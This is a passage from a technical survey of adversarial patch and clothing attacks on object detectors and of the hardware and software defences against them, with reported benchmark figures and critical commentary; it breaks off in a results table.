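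In systems that reuse features from key frames, the reported overhead was 14.6% to 28.6%. This is lower than one would expect, because the frames in between need little computation, so the extra work on key frames should be a larger share of the total. If such a system normally needs 0.6 of a full run per frame, an extra 0.23 would be an increase of 38%. The paper does not explain the difference.

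Key frames would also take much longer than the average frame. In simulation, Themis processed about 36 frames per second when the detector ran on every frame and about 59 when it reused features. At 36 frames per second, a frame takes 28 milliseconds on average, which is within the frame budget. Without the defence, the average would be about 23 milliseconds. A key frame would take 3.3 times as long as that, or about 76 milliseconds, which is more than two frame budgets. The system would catch up over the following frames, but the boxes for the key frame would arrive late, and a car at 60 kilometres per hour travels about 1.3 metres in 76 milliseconds.

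This delay varies between scenes because each candidate adds a masked run. A street full of posters and bright signs could produce more candidates than a person walking past a camera. A factor of 3.3 would correspond to 2.3 masked runs per frame if each took as long as a normal run, or about five with the average saving from reuse. The paper does not say whether the 3.3 includes reuse.

Newer detectors leave more time for the defence. At 3.3 times its normal running time, the smallest YOLO26 model would need 5.6 milliseconds per frame on a T4 graphics card, so a system could run the full procedure on every frame. The largest model would need 39 milliseconds and narrowly miss the deadline. Neither estimate includes the search, which is slow on a graphics card.

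### Which figures are simulated

Han and colleagues designed the chip but did not manufacture it. They described its circuits in a hardware design language and found their area by laying them out in design software for a 28-nanometre process. They used a simulator to get the running times and energy use. They also loaded a version of the design onto a ZCU104, a development board with a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture, and measured how fast it ran.

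| Quantity | Detector runs on every frame | Detector reuses features | How obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added chip area | 1.08% | 1.08% | Design software |
| Reported time overhead | 15.5% to 25.0% | 14.6% to 28.6% | Simulation |
| Frames per second | About 36 | About 59 | Simulation |
| Frames per second on the board | 22 | 35 | Measurement |

The defence's circuits add 0.136 square millimetres to a chip of 12.60 square millimetres. The masked neuron buffer, which holds 8 kilobytes for each of the four arrays, takes up 93% of the added area. The search circuit takes up 0.07% of the chip's area, and the voting circuit hardly any. The extra runs also take time and energy for as long as the camera is on, even when no patch is in view.

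Han and colleagues compare the simulated chip's energy use with that of a Titan V, a graphics card from 2017. The Titan V used 9.5 to 29.7 times as much energy. The chip was also 16 to 60 times as fast as a desktop processor from 2013. Much of this advantage comes from the accelerator, which would outperform general-purpose hardware even without the defence. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much energy the defence adds to a chip that already has an accelerator. The added energy probably scales with the extra computation, so the percentage increase should be closer to the time overhead than to the 1% area overhead.

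The board test is the best evidence on speed, but it covers only YOLOv2. The manufacturer's YOLOv2 demonstration, which has no defence, runs at 24 frames per second on this board. With Themis and the detector running on every frame, the rate was 22, so each frame took about 9% longer, much less than the 25.0% from the simulation for the same detector. The demonstration may have been slow for other reasons, in which case the comparison would understate the slowdown caused by Themis. At 22 frames per second, the system misses the real-time deadline.

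With reused features, the system runs at 35 frames per second, which meets the deadline. Reusing features saves time with or without the defence, so this result doesn't show that the defence makes detection faster. A fair baseline would be the same system on the same board with the defence switched off, but the paper gives no figure for this.

### Chips that detect an attack without undoing it

Some accelerators with built-in defences only decide whether an input is adversarial. *DNNGuard* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2020) runs a second network alongside the main one to do this. A processor core on the same chip handles calculations that don't suit the accelerator. A shared buffer lets the second network read the main network's feature maps without copying them, and switches let each multiplier work for either network. The scheduler, buffer control and switches use about 9.9% of the power.

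The design was on average 1.42 times as fast as a pair of separate accelerators with the same total number of multipliers and amount of memory. This reduces the time needed to run two networks, but the comparison does not include a chip with no defence. *HASI* (2021), which describes a competing design, criticises the separate network for the resources it uses.

*Ptolemy* (Gan, Qiu and colleagues, 2020) avoids a second large network by examining how the main one reached its answer. For each class, it records which values in the network contribute most to the output on correctly classified training pictures. When a new picture arrives, the chip identifies the most important values in the same way and measures how much they overlap with the record for the predicted class. If a picture is labelled "stop sign" but its important values are unlike those of other stop signs, a small program classifies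 it as an attack.

The slowdown depends heavily on how carefully the chip traces these values. The fastest version added 2.1% to the running time of the eight-layer network AlexNet, because it worked on one layer while the accelerator computed the next. The most accurate version took 12.3 times as long as normal on AlexNet and 195 times as long on the 18-layer ResNet18. The additions took up 5.2% of the chip's area, but this was only 0.08 square millimetres because the chip was small and the simulated process was finer, at 15 nanometres. Themis adds more square millimetres, so the two percentages are a poor guide to which design is simpler.

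Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *DNNShield*, argue that a defence should aim to detect attacks, because trying to recover the correct label often fails. Their chip runs the network again with some of its weights randomly left out and checks how much the output changes. It leaves out more weights when the network is more confident. This detected 86% of attacks on one classifier and 88% on another. They also tested methods from earlier accelerators that try to recover the correct label by calculating with deliberate imprecision. These methods corrected fewer than 20% of the attacks that made the network very confident in the wrong label.

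That argument is convincing for the attacks they tested, which make faint changes all over the picture and leave no region to cut out. But a mask can remove a patch, so recovery is a more realistic aim against patches.

| Design | Added to the chip | Running time | Result of a successful defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DNNGuard* | Parts using about 9.9% of the power | 1.42 times as fast as two separate accelerators | Alarm |
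| *Ptolemy* | 5.2% of the area | 1.02 to 195 times normal | Alarm |
| *DNNShield* | Under 2.65% of the area, under 5.1% of the power | 1.53 to 2 times normal | Alarm |
| Themis | 1.08% of the area | 3.3 times normal on key frames, about 1.2 on average | Corrected boxes |

The running times cannot be used to rank the designs, because the designs use different networks and baselines. Another difference is that *Ptolemy* and *DNNShield* tested classifiers, which usually need less computation than detectors.

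### Later designs

Chen and Ray (2023), in *GERALT*, took the reuse of computation further. A small network checks the picture for an attack, and the classifier then continues from that network's features instead of starting from the pixels. On a reconfigurable chip, GERALT ran about three times as fast as standard accelerator designs. But they tested it on traffic signs with faint changes to the whole picture rather than patches, and it detects attacks without removing them.

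Work on patches has mostly moved to software for ordinary hardware. Like Themis, *EdgeShield* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2024) detects patches from large values in a network's early layers, but it doesn't use a search window. It runs only the first two layers of the VGG-16 classifier, averages the filter values at each position and compares the highest average with a threshold. If that average exceeds the threshold, the device discards the picture instead of sending it to a server. This took 55% to 97% less energy than running a full network and was 2.5 to 30 times as fast.

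The method detected nearly all patches covering 6% of the picture, including patches made for four other networks. But the usual threshold lets through only 95% of clean pictures, so a camera running at 30 frames per second would lose one or two clean frames every second. During an attack, it would send nothing.

In *ARES* (2025), a car normally runs a fast detector and switches to a slow certified one only when it detects an attack, which raised the frame rate by a factor of up to 8.9. The certificate therefore doesn't protect the car against a patch that the attack detector misses. On small devices, software can still be far too slow for live video. *PatchBlock* (2026) gives running times of 0.3 to 1.4 seconds for person detection, depending on the computer.

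## 2021–2024: Patch finders built on training, statistics and image generators

Most other defences from 2021 to 2024 examine the picture once, decide which pixels belong to a patch, overwrite them and pass the result to an ordinary detector, whereas Themis reruns the detector for each suspicious region. How well these defences work depends on how well they can tell a patch from a poster, a hedge or a patterned shirt. Some learn the difference from examples of patches, and others use a general property that sets patches apart from ordinary pictures.

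### Ad-YOLO: the patch as one more class

The detector itself can learn to find patches. Ji, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial YOLO*, observed that YOLOv2 is good at detecting two overlapping objects, so they added a "patch" class to its last layer and retrained it. For each candidate box, YOLOv2 outputs four coordinates, an object confidence and a probability for each of n classes, or n + 5 numbers in total. The new detector, Ad-YOLO, outputs n + 6. It learns to report both the person and the patch on the person's chest without masking anything, so it takes hardly any extra time.

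To get varied examples, Ji and colleagues made patches against YOLOv2, retrained it on pictures containing them, made new patches against the retrained model, and repeated this until they had 200 patches from four models. They used 160 for training and 40 for testing. On INRIA, a set of pedestrian photographs, a patch made against YOLOv2 cut its AP for people from 88.1 to 33.9, while a patch made against Ad-YOLO cut that model's AP only from 86.9 to 80.3. The best of the models retrained without the extra class kept an AP of 61.7.

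The figure of 80.3 is probably too high. The 40 test patches, which came from attacks on other models, lowered Ad-YOLO's AP to 77.8. A patch optimised against Ad-YOLO itself should lower it further, so the optimisation probably did not find the strongest attack. The method also requires retraining each detector it protects, which took four days on four graphics cards.

### SAC: outline the patch, then complete the square

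In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) left the detector unchanged and put a separate patch finder, SAC, in front of it. SAC relies on patches having a recognisable texture and on the defender knowing their likely shape, normally a square.

SAC first runs a U-Net, a pixel-labelling network, to estimate the probability that each pixel belongs to a patch. Pixels above 0.5 form a rough mask. The first round of training used about 50,000 images with patches made to attack Faster R-CNN. An attacker who knows about the U-Net could design a patch that it fails to outline, so a second round used patches optimised to fool the U-Net itself. This round needs neither the detector nor hand-drawn labels, because the program sets where each patch is pasted, which gives the correct mask.

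The second step fills gaps in the rough mask M. It compares M with every possible square Q of s by s pixels and accepts the square if

d(M, Q) / s² ≤ γ

Here d(M, Q) is the number of pixels where M and Q differ, and γ is the tolerance. The final mask covers every accepted square, and SAC paints the masked area black. If the true patch is within the tolerance, the mask is certain to cover all of it. SAC starts with a tolerance of 0.1 and raises it through 0.37 and 0.56 towards 0.99, stopping as soon as it accepts any square. If it accepts none in 15 attempts, it treats the picture as clean.

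In an invented example, the patch is 100 by 100 pixels. The network marks 80% of it, evenly spread, and 500 stray pixels elsewhere. This mask differs from the true square by 2,500 pixels (2,000 missed and 500 stray), which is 0.25 of the patch's area. At a tolerance of 0.1, SAC accepts no squares. At 0.37, it accepts the true square and squares shifted sideways by up to 7 pixels, so the final mask is slightly larger than the patch.

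Liu and colleagues tested SAC with Faster R-CNN on 1,000 COCO pictures, each with one patch of this size. At an IoU of 0.5, mAP was 49.0 on clean pictures, 14.4 under attack without SAC, and 45.0 under attack with it. An adaptive attack lowered mAP with SAC only to 44.0. Most of this resistance came from the second round of training. Under the adaptive attack, mAP was 18.7 after the first round alone, 40.5 after both rounds, and 44.0 with the completed squares as well.

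The completion rule works poorly with more than one patch. Suppose a picture contains two well-separated patches of 100 by 100 pixels, and the network outlines both perfectly. A square over one patch differs from the mask on all 10,000 pixels of the other, so the ratio is 1 and SAC never accepts the square. The final mask is then empty. For patches of unknown shape, SAC adds the rough mask to the completed one, which would avoid this failure.

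There is little evidence on printed patches. In 138 photographs of patches meant to make a detector report false objects, SAC cut the number of successful attacks from 11 (8.0%) to 3 (2.2%). *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) reports that naturalistic patches, which look like ordinary pictures, evaded SAC, and suggests this was because SAC had been trained on patches that look like noise.

### PatchZero and NAPGuard

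*PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) also classifies every pixel but makes no assumption about the patch's shape or size. It relies only on patches being highly textured and unlike natural images. It widens its mask by a few pixels to cover the patch's border, then replaces each masked pixel with the dataset's average pixel value.

Training again has two stages. The first uses patches that attack only the detector. The second generates new patches at every training step that attack the detector and the patch finder together. Starting with the second kind would work poorly, because an untrained finder gives the attack misleading information about how to improve the patch.

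PatchZero's main test on an object detector used Faster R-CNN and VOC images with patches of 120 by 120 pixels. AP was 49.2 on clean images, 6.5 under attack and 41.5 under attack with PatchZero. A perfect mask would have given 43.0, so errors in locating these patches lowered AP by only 1.5 points. Under an adaptive attack, AP with PatchZero fell to 35.1. PatchZero sometimes missed patches whose texture resembled the background.

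NAPGuard, from 2024, is a separate object detector that draws a box around each patch and gives it a confidence score. It targets naturalistic patches, and it too has to learn from examples. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested it on new patches made against YOLOv2. On INRIA, the dataset used to train NAPGuard, its AP was 99.5 at an IoU of 0.5. On four datasets with higher-resolution pictures, its AP was between 42.9 and 58.2 because it often drew boxes too small or missed the patch entirely.

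### Jedi: look for disorder

A finder might avoid this dependence on examples by measuring something that every effective patch needs. Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, proposed entropy, a measure of how unpredictable pixel values are. If a share pᵢ of the pixels in a small window has brightness i, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A window with a single shade has an entropy of 0 bits, one split equally between two shades has 1 bit, and one that uses 256 shades equally has 8 bits. Tarchoun and colleagues argue that a patch must have high entropy because its small area has to hold enough information to fool a network in many scenes. In their samples, patches had a mean entropy at least 30% higher than natural images. When they optimised a patch from a plain starting image, its entropy rose almost to the level of random noise.

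Jedi slides a window over the picture to make a map of local entropy and keeps the places above a threshold:

threshold = μ + (w₁ + w₂) · σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of entropy in clean pictures. The weight w₁ sets how cautious the defence is, and w₂ adjusts the threshold to the current picture, since a busy street has more entropy than a clear sky. In an invented example where μ = 5, σ = 0.8 and the weights add up to 1.5, the threshold is 6.2. A plain wall at 3 falls below it and a patch at 6.9 exceeds it, but so does a hedge at 6.4.

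Jedi then removes small scattered spots, which usually come from the edges of ordinary objects. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, turns the remaining spots into a complete patch outline. It learned from simulated masks showing likely patch locations and possible sizes and shapes, so it needs no examples of patch patterns. Finally, Jedi inpaints the region, filling it from the edge inwards with weighted averages of nearby pixels.

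Jedi worked much better on indoor pictures than on outdoor ones. Against the patch of Thys and colleagues, it raised YOLO's AP on the indoor CASIA pictures from 39.6 to 88.2, close to the 91.5 on clean pictures. On the outdoor INRIA pictures, it raised AP only from 12.2 to 28.0, compared with 53.2 on clean pictures. Outdoor scenes contain more natural disorder, which probably explains much of the difference.

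According to the paper's summary, Jedi finds 90% of patches on average. In the paper's table of four tests, it found 87% to 93% of patches in three, but only 39% of naturalistic patches on INRIA, where local gradients smoothing found 73%. The average across all four is 78%. The claim that even naturalistic patches have high entropy therefore has weaker support than the summary implies.

Tarchoun and colleagues also tried to make a patch with low entropy. At regular intervals during the optimisation, they merged similar colours until the patch's entropy was below a set limit. With the strictest limit, some patches got past Jedi, but the attack's success rate fell from 64% to 8%. The test used an image classifier and only this way of reducing entropy.

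### Z-Mask and PAD

Z-Mask, the defence by Rossolini and colleagues, assumes that a patch has to produce unusually strong values inside the network. It expresses each value v as a z-score,

z = (v − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation that are normal for that part of the network. If the normal mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2, a value of 9 has a z-score of 3. Z-Mask looks for connected regions with high scores in both early and deep layers, combines the results and masks the matching pixels. Because a z-score uses a fixed idea of what is normal, a bright reflection elsewhere in the frame does not raise the threshold, as it does in Themis.

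*PAD* (2024) assumes that a patch doesn't fit its surroundings, because it was made separately and then added to the scene. It compares regions of the picture to find those that have little in common with their neighbours. A general segmentation model, which can outline objects of any kind, then gives these regions precise borders, and PAD paints them black. PAD needs no training on patches. But many ordinary things also differ from their surroundings, and *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* reports that PAD mistook buildings behind pedestrians for patches.

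### NutNet: find what a small network cannot redraw

In *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested SAC with YOLOv3 on INRIA. A patch cut AP from 0.961 to 0.206, and SAC raised it only to 0.456. They attribute such results to training on particular patches, and wanted a finder trained without any patches. Their defence, NutNet, learns what ordinary images look like and treats anything else as suspicious.

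NutNet cuts a frame of 416 by 416 pixels into 1,024 blocks of 13 by 13 and passes each one through an autoencoder. A small patch can fill most of a block, even though it takes up little of the whole frame. Lin and colleagues chose the block size because the smallest effective patches in earlier attacks were about a thirtieth of the picture's height. The autoencoder has only about 5,000 adjustable values, compared with more than a million in SAC's network.

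The training uses both clean pictures and pictures with blocks of random noise pasted in, because an autoencoder trained only on clean pictures might learn to copy any input, including patches. The autoencoder has to reproduce the clean pictures but output noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for the altered ones. As a result, it fails to reproduce unfamiliar patterns, including, in the tests, patches that looked quite different from the training noise.

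NutNet then measures the difference between each block and its reconstruction, and masks a pixel if

block error > κ₁ and pixel error > κ₂

A block's error is the average error of its pixels. With κ₁ = 0.12 and κ₂ = 0.2, in a block on a patch with an average error of 0.30, NutNet would mask a pixel with an error of 0.35 but not one with an error of 0.10. In a block of wall with an average error of 0.05, it would not mask even a pixel with an error of 0.25. The first condition prevents NutNet from masking isolated errors in clean areas, and the second makes the mask follow the patch's outline. YOLOv3's AP under attack was 0.837 with both conditions, 0.763 with only the first and 0.687 with only the second. NutNet fills the masked pixels with grey.

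In the main test, on YOLOv2 and the INRIA dataset, NutNet raised AP for people from 0.310 to 0.780 against the patch of Thys and colleagues. AP on clean pictures was 0.847 without the defence. NutNet also works against appearing attacks, which many defences do not address. It reduced YOLOv2's AP for a false stop sign from 0.900 to 0.041, where lower is better. In video footage, a printed patch hid a person in 83.0% of frames without NutNet and 0.7% with it.

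The thresholds have to balance these two kinds of attack. Higher thresholds make NutNet mask fewer harmless pixels, which helps the detector find real people, but they also leave more of an appearing patch visible. At the highest settings tested, YOLOv2's AP on clean pictures was 0.877, but false people again appeared with an AP of 0.457. At the lowest settings, the false people disappeared, but AP on clean pictures fell to 0.800.

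Lin and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack that tried to lower both the detector's scores and the reconstruction error, but these two aims conflicted throughout the optimisation. Under one such patch, YOLOv2's AP was 0.520 without NutNet and 0.786 with it. The attack left out the masking step, whose yes-or-no decisions are hard to optimise against. Chiang and colleagues had already overcome this difficulty when attacking the digital watermarking defence, as did the adaptive attack on SAC, so a stronger attack on NutNet may be possible.

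### DIFFender: find and repaint with an image generator

*DIFFender* (2023) uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into realistic pictures by removing the noise in small steps. An extended version of the paper, *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024), shows that adding noise to the whole picture and then removing it is not enough, because any amount of noise that destroys the patch also changes the rest of the scene.

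DIFFender therefore separates finding the patch from removing it. It first locates the patch from anomalies in the diffusion model's output, on the assumption that a patch does not follow the patterns of natural images. The same model then repaints only that region. DIFFender adapts the model to both tasks by tuning the text prompts that guide it.

The 2023 paper reports better results than earlier defences, including SAC and Jedi, but on ImageNet classifiers. Those results show that a generator can remove a patch well enough for a classifier to label the image correctly. A detector also has to place a box around the object, and may have to do so 30 times a second.

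### What to put in place of the patch

SAC and PAD fill the region with black, PatchZero with the average pixel value and NutNet with grey. The average has an advantage because networks usually subtract it from every pixel before the first layer, so the filled region becomes zero and adds nothing to the filters' sums. A black rectangle becomes a block of strongly negative values with sharp edges. Liu and colleagues suggest retraining the detector on pictures with random black blocks to make it less sensitive to them.

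Covering a patch with any plain colour still leaves part of the object hidden. Lin and colleagues measured this effect by replacing the patch with a grey one of the same size. The table gives YOLOv2's AP for people on INRIA. Patch height is given as a share of the diagonal of the person's box.

| Patch height | Patch, no defence | Patch, with NutNet | Plain grey patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.327 | 0.762 | 0.798 |
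| 30% | 0.066 | 0.656 | 0.672 |
| 40% | 0.023 | 0.344 | 0.334 |

With the largest patch, NutNet did as well as can be expected from grey filling, but its AP was still far below the 0.847 on clean pictures. A more accurate finder would not help much, because the remaining loss comes from covering the person.

Inpainting can recover some of it. When Lin and colleagues added a network that redraws the missing region, AP against four patches rose by about 4 points on average, but the frame rate fell to 43% of what it had been. For one patch, it fell from 41 to about 18 frames per second, too slow for real-time use. Jedi uses a simpler form of inpainting that averages nearby pixels, meant only to remove the patch's effect, not to restore the original picture.

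How exact the mask must be depends on the attacker. Randomly masking half the pixels of an ordinary patch raised YOLOv2's AP from 0.218 to 0.722, and masking 90% raised it only to 0.783. Xu and colleagues, however, found on satellite pictures that missing about 1% of a patch's pixels, mostly at its border, could reduce a classifier's accuracy. They had optimised each patch for a single picture and with knowledge of the finder, so the optimisation could use whatever pixels the mask missed. In the 2025 comparison by Zheng and colleagues, NutNet protected detectors best, even though NAPGuard located patches most accurately.

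## From 2021: Patches that look natural, cover clothing or transfer between detectors

Most patch finders rely on a patch being small and looking out of place. From 2021, researchers designed patches that look like ordinary pictures, and patterns that cover a whole garment. They also improved transfer between detectors, which had been poor in early patches, so an attacker needs to know less about the target detector. These gains usually made the attack weaker or easier for people to notice.

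### Patches that look like ordinary pictures

In 2021, Yu-Chih-Tuan Hu and colleagues published a method for making natural-looking patches against detectors. As *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) explains, it uses an image generator, trained on real photographs, that turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The attacker adjusts those numbers, not the pixels, until the picture lowers the detector's scores, so the patch stays close to what the generator normally produces. According to *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), patterns that resemble objects attract less attention and survive printing and photographing better. *Diffusion to Confusion*, which uses a diffusion model as the generator, reports more natural pictures than earlier methods but describes the strength of the attack only as "acceptable".

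The constraint weakens the attack by ruling out most of the patterns an attacker could otherwise use. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on eight detectors, and the 2021 naturalistic patch was weaker than the 2019 method of Thys and colleagues on all eight. It left YOLOv3 with an mAP of 34.9, compared with 13.9 for the older method, and YOLOv9 with 24.1, compared with 15.8.

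In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) included a plain grey patch, which shows how much of the effect comes from covering the object. On COCO, the detector SSD had an mAP of 56.9 with the grey patch, 45.7 with a naturalistic patch and 37.5 with a patch made by the 2019 method. Neither adversarial patch was made for SSD. Compared with the grey patch, the naturalistic patch lowered mAP by 11.2 points, a little over half the 19.4-point drop from the 2019-method patch.

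### Patterns that cover a whole garment

A single patch on a shirt works only when it faces the camera. Printing many copies doesn't help much, because the camera often sees parts of several copies rather than a complete one. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, measured this in digital tests on YOLOv2. The complete patch from Thys and colleagues cut AP from 1 to 0.352, but a random section of fabric covered in copies of it cut AP only to 0.827. Hu, Huang and colleagues designed a repeating texture meant to work from any section, and random sections cut AP to 0.362.

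The researchers had the fabric made into T-shirts, skirts and dresses. Three people turned in a circle two metres from a camera, indoors and outdoors, which gave 192 frames per garment. YOLOv2 missed people wearing the dress in 89% of frames, the T-shirt in 77% and the skirt in 29%, averaged over confidence thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. When the researchers compared detectors, using a texture made for each, the miss rate was 74% for YOLOv2, 70% for YOLOv3, 93% for Faster R-CNN and 86% for Mask R-CNN, a related two-stage detector. For YOLOv3, they first shrank the frames by half.

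The success rate was close to 100% from the front and back, but it fell with distance and was lower from the side, where the camera sees less of the fabric. The attacker therefore has to wear a lot of the pattern, and Hu and colleagues say the pattern does not transfer very well to other detectors. But masking a dress would hide most of its wearer, so even a defence that found the pattern perfectly would be little help.

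Later designs made the fabric look less strange. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (2023) describes clothes that resemble ordinary camouflage. Volunteers rated the clothes as natural. The clothes hid the wearer from several angles but worked poorly on some detectors they were not made for. *AdvTiles* (2026) builds a camouflage pattern from small tiles and reports an average success rate of 86.2% across several detectors. It also reports tests of real garments made with the pattern, at various distances and angles.

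### One set of clothes against nine defences

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, first tested feature-norm clipping against larger patches. This defence limits unusually strong values inside the network and makes no assumption about patch size. With patches a fifth as wide as the diagonal of the person's box, clipping kept the AP of Faster R-CNN above 53, compared with 37.3 without a defence. When the patches were one and a half times as wide and designed with knowledge of the clipping, it no longer helped.

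They then designed a shirt and trousers to fool three versions of Faster R-CNN at once. One had no defence, one used clipping, and the third had undergone adversarial training, meaning it had learned from attacked pictures, though these contained only faint changes to the whole image, not patches. Two people wore the clothes and turned in a circle in front of a camera. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector missed them, along with results for clothes designed only against the undefended detector.

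| Defence | Clothes made against the undefended detector | Clothes made against three versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| SAC | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| NAPGuard | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Feature-norm clipping | 95.3% | 98.4% |
| Jedi | 78.9% | 87.5% |
| Local gradients smoothing | 28.1% | 82.8% |
| Adversarial training | 5.5% | 64.8% |

The clothes made against three versions also beat three other defences, with success rates from 69.5% to 94.5%. SAC and NAPGuard gave exactly the same results as the undefended detector, so these two finders probably masked nothing that mattered. In simulated pictures, SAC also masked too much, lowering AP from 88.5 to 48.5 for people in harmless clothes with random patterns.

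Gradient smoothing and adversarial training looked effective until the attacker prepared for a defence. The clothes defeated smoothing even though Zhang and colleagues had not optimised them against it. To make the attack this strong, they did not try to make the clothes look natural.

### Patches for detectors the attacker has not seen

T-SEA, which Hao Huang and colleagues published in 2023, needs access to only one detector. It randomly alters the pictures, the detector and the patch during optimisation to keep the patch from depending too much on that detector's details.

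Zhu and colleagues' AdvAD optimises a patch against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, adjusting the weight given to each detector. SSD was the only detector they tested that the patch had not been optimised against. On COCO, AdvAD lowered SSD's mAP to 32.1, compared with 40.1 for T-SEA and 37.5 for the 2019 method. T-SEA therefore transferred slightly worse in this test than the older method it was meant to improve on. AdvAD beat the 2019 method by 5.4 points on COCO but by only 2.5 on VOC. Zhu and colleagues also tested printed patches on vehicles and people, but they give only example pictures and no success rate.

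Yan and colleagues' TriPatch lowers the detector's scores, shifts its boxes and interferes with the removal of duplicate boxes. They made a patch against each of eight detectors and tested it on all eight, using the INRIA pedestrian photographs. The paper's text and table differ on which detector was attacked in each test. The text is more plausible, because if the table were right, a patch made for YOLOv2 would have fooled YOLOv9 much better than YOLOv9's own patch did. If the text is right, YOLOv9's mAP fell from 100 to 7.0 with its own patch and to between 14.8 and 25.7 with the patches made for the other detectors.

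In the physical test, volunteers wore a patch 24 centimetres square at distances of 0.5 to 1.5 metres from the camera and angles of up to 30 degrees. Yan and colleagues describe the success rates as high but acknowledge that the patch could look more natural. These distances are short for surveillance, whereas the 2019 T-shirt worked up to about 4 metres away.

### How well patches work on driving pictures

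Most of these methods measure success by mAP, which can exaggerate the danger on a road. Suppose a pedestrian is 200 pixels tall, and a patch makes the detector box only the upper 90 pixels. The IoU is 90 / 200 = 0.45, so the box counts as wrong, but a car would still brake for the pedestrian. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* shows pictures in which T-SEA cut mAP to nearly zero although the detector still found part of every person.

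The paper therefore proposes instead to count an attack on a picture as successful if at least one person in it has no box overlapping them. This is stricter for each person but can be more lenient for the picture, because everyone in it wears a patch. If a patch hid each person 20% of the time, independently of the others, a picture of five people would count as a success 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% of the time. The measure therefore doesn't give the risk to a particular pedestrian.

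Driving pictures are also harder to attack because they are at least 1,200 pixels wide and most pedestrians in them are small, whereas attackers usually optimise patches on pictures about 600 pixels wide. The paper introduces P³A, which prepares a patch for smaller pedestrians and lowers the boxes' scores and IoU at the same time. The researchers tested P³A and T-SEA on seven driving datasets from four collections, pasting the patches in digitally.

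They made patches against eight detectors in turn. For the seven other than SSD, the average success rate by the new measure was 36% to 51% for T-SEA and 45% to 59% for P³A, depending on the detector used to make the patch. Results also varied between datasets. A P³A patch made against YOLOv5 succeeded on 37% of pictures from KITTI and 62% of those from nuImages.

### Attacks that need only the detector's scores

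Transfer attacks still require a detector on which to develop the patch. *Patch of Invisibility* (Lapid et al., 2023) instead searches an image generator's outputs for a natural-looking patch, using only the scores from the detector under attack. This search took up to 110,000 queries.

PatchBandit, the method in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, makes a separate patch for each picture, without trying to make it look natural. It chooses the patch's position and pattern by trial, and enlarges the patch only when progress stalls. An attack counts as successful if the score of the most confidently detected class falls by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or below. This includes cases where the detector still finds the object but labels it as something else, such as a boat labelled as a cat.

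| Detector | Success with growing patch | Median area of growing patch | Success with patch fixed at 3.7% of picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5% | 8.3% | 48.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.7% | 0.9% | 66.2% |
| YOLOS | 59.1% | 8.3% | 36.0% |

Less visible patches therefore fail more often. The result for Faster R-CNN is doubtful because the paper lists a typical drop in confidence of only 0.075, well below the 0.25 required for success. The number of queries is also unclear, since the paper gives a median of 49 in one place and 1,079 in another for the same attack on YOLOv5.

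The physical test used four photographs of bottles with a printed patch, taken from about half a metre away. YOLOv5 classified the bottle as a chair in one and a television in another. In the other two it still detected a bottle but put the bounding box in the wrong place. This is little evidence that the method would work on live video, where the picture changes before the attacker can finish testing patches on it.

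### Training the detector to resist

Adversarial training does not require finding the patch, so it could work even when the pattern covers the whole person. It also adds no time per frame, because it changes the detector's weights without adding any steps. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, adapted it to patches and patterned clothing. The aim is to find the weights θ that minimise

E[max L(f(x + M · p + g), y)]

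Here x is a training picture, y its correct boxes, f the detector with weights θ, and L the detector's error. The attack consists of a patch p, a mask M that confines the patch to part of an object, and faint noise g over the whole picture. The maximum is over the possible attacks, and E is the average over training pictures.

Training on small patches alone gave no protection against adversarial clothing, while training on very large ones hid so much of the object that the detector learned poorly. PBCAT combines a patch, which may alter each pixel by up to 64 brightness levels out of 255, with noise, which may alter each pixel by up to 4. It places the patch at random within the object's box, divides it into 64 small squares, and keeps the half of those squares where changing the pixels affects the detector's error most.

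Adversarial training normally takes a lot of computation because each attack requires several network passes to build before the detector can train on it. One earlier method for classifiers tries t positions in each of k steps. With n objects in the picture, it would need n × k × (1 + t) passes for each weight update, or 250 passes for five objects, ten steps and four positions.

PBCAT needs one pass per update. The same backward calculation can give both the change to the weights that reduces the error and the change to the picture that increases it, and PBCAT makes both changes at once. It uses each batch of pictures eight times in a row, which lets the attack grow stronger, and goes through the dataset an eighth as often to keep the number of updates the same.

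Training Faster R-CNN with PBCAT took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 for the earlier adversarial training that used only faint noise. Li and colleagues describe the computation as comparable to that of normal training, but give no time for it. The 44 hours also exclude the earlier adversarial training of the network's front part on a large set of photographs. No front part trained this way was available for current YOLO models, so they did not test PBCAT on the most widely used real-time detectors.

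The table gives the AP of Faster R-CNN for people at an IoU of 0.5. The attacker optimised each pattern with knowledge of the defence. All the attacks were digital.

| Defence | No attack | Patch of Thys and colleagues | Repeating texture | Camouflage clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| SAC | 96.2 | 57.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Jedi | 92.3 | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
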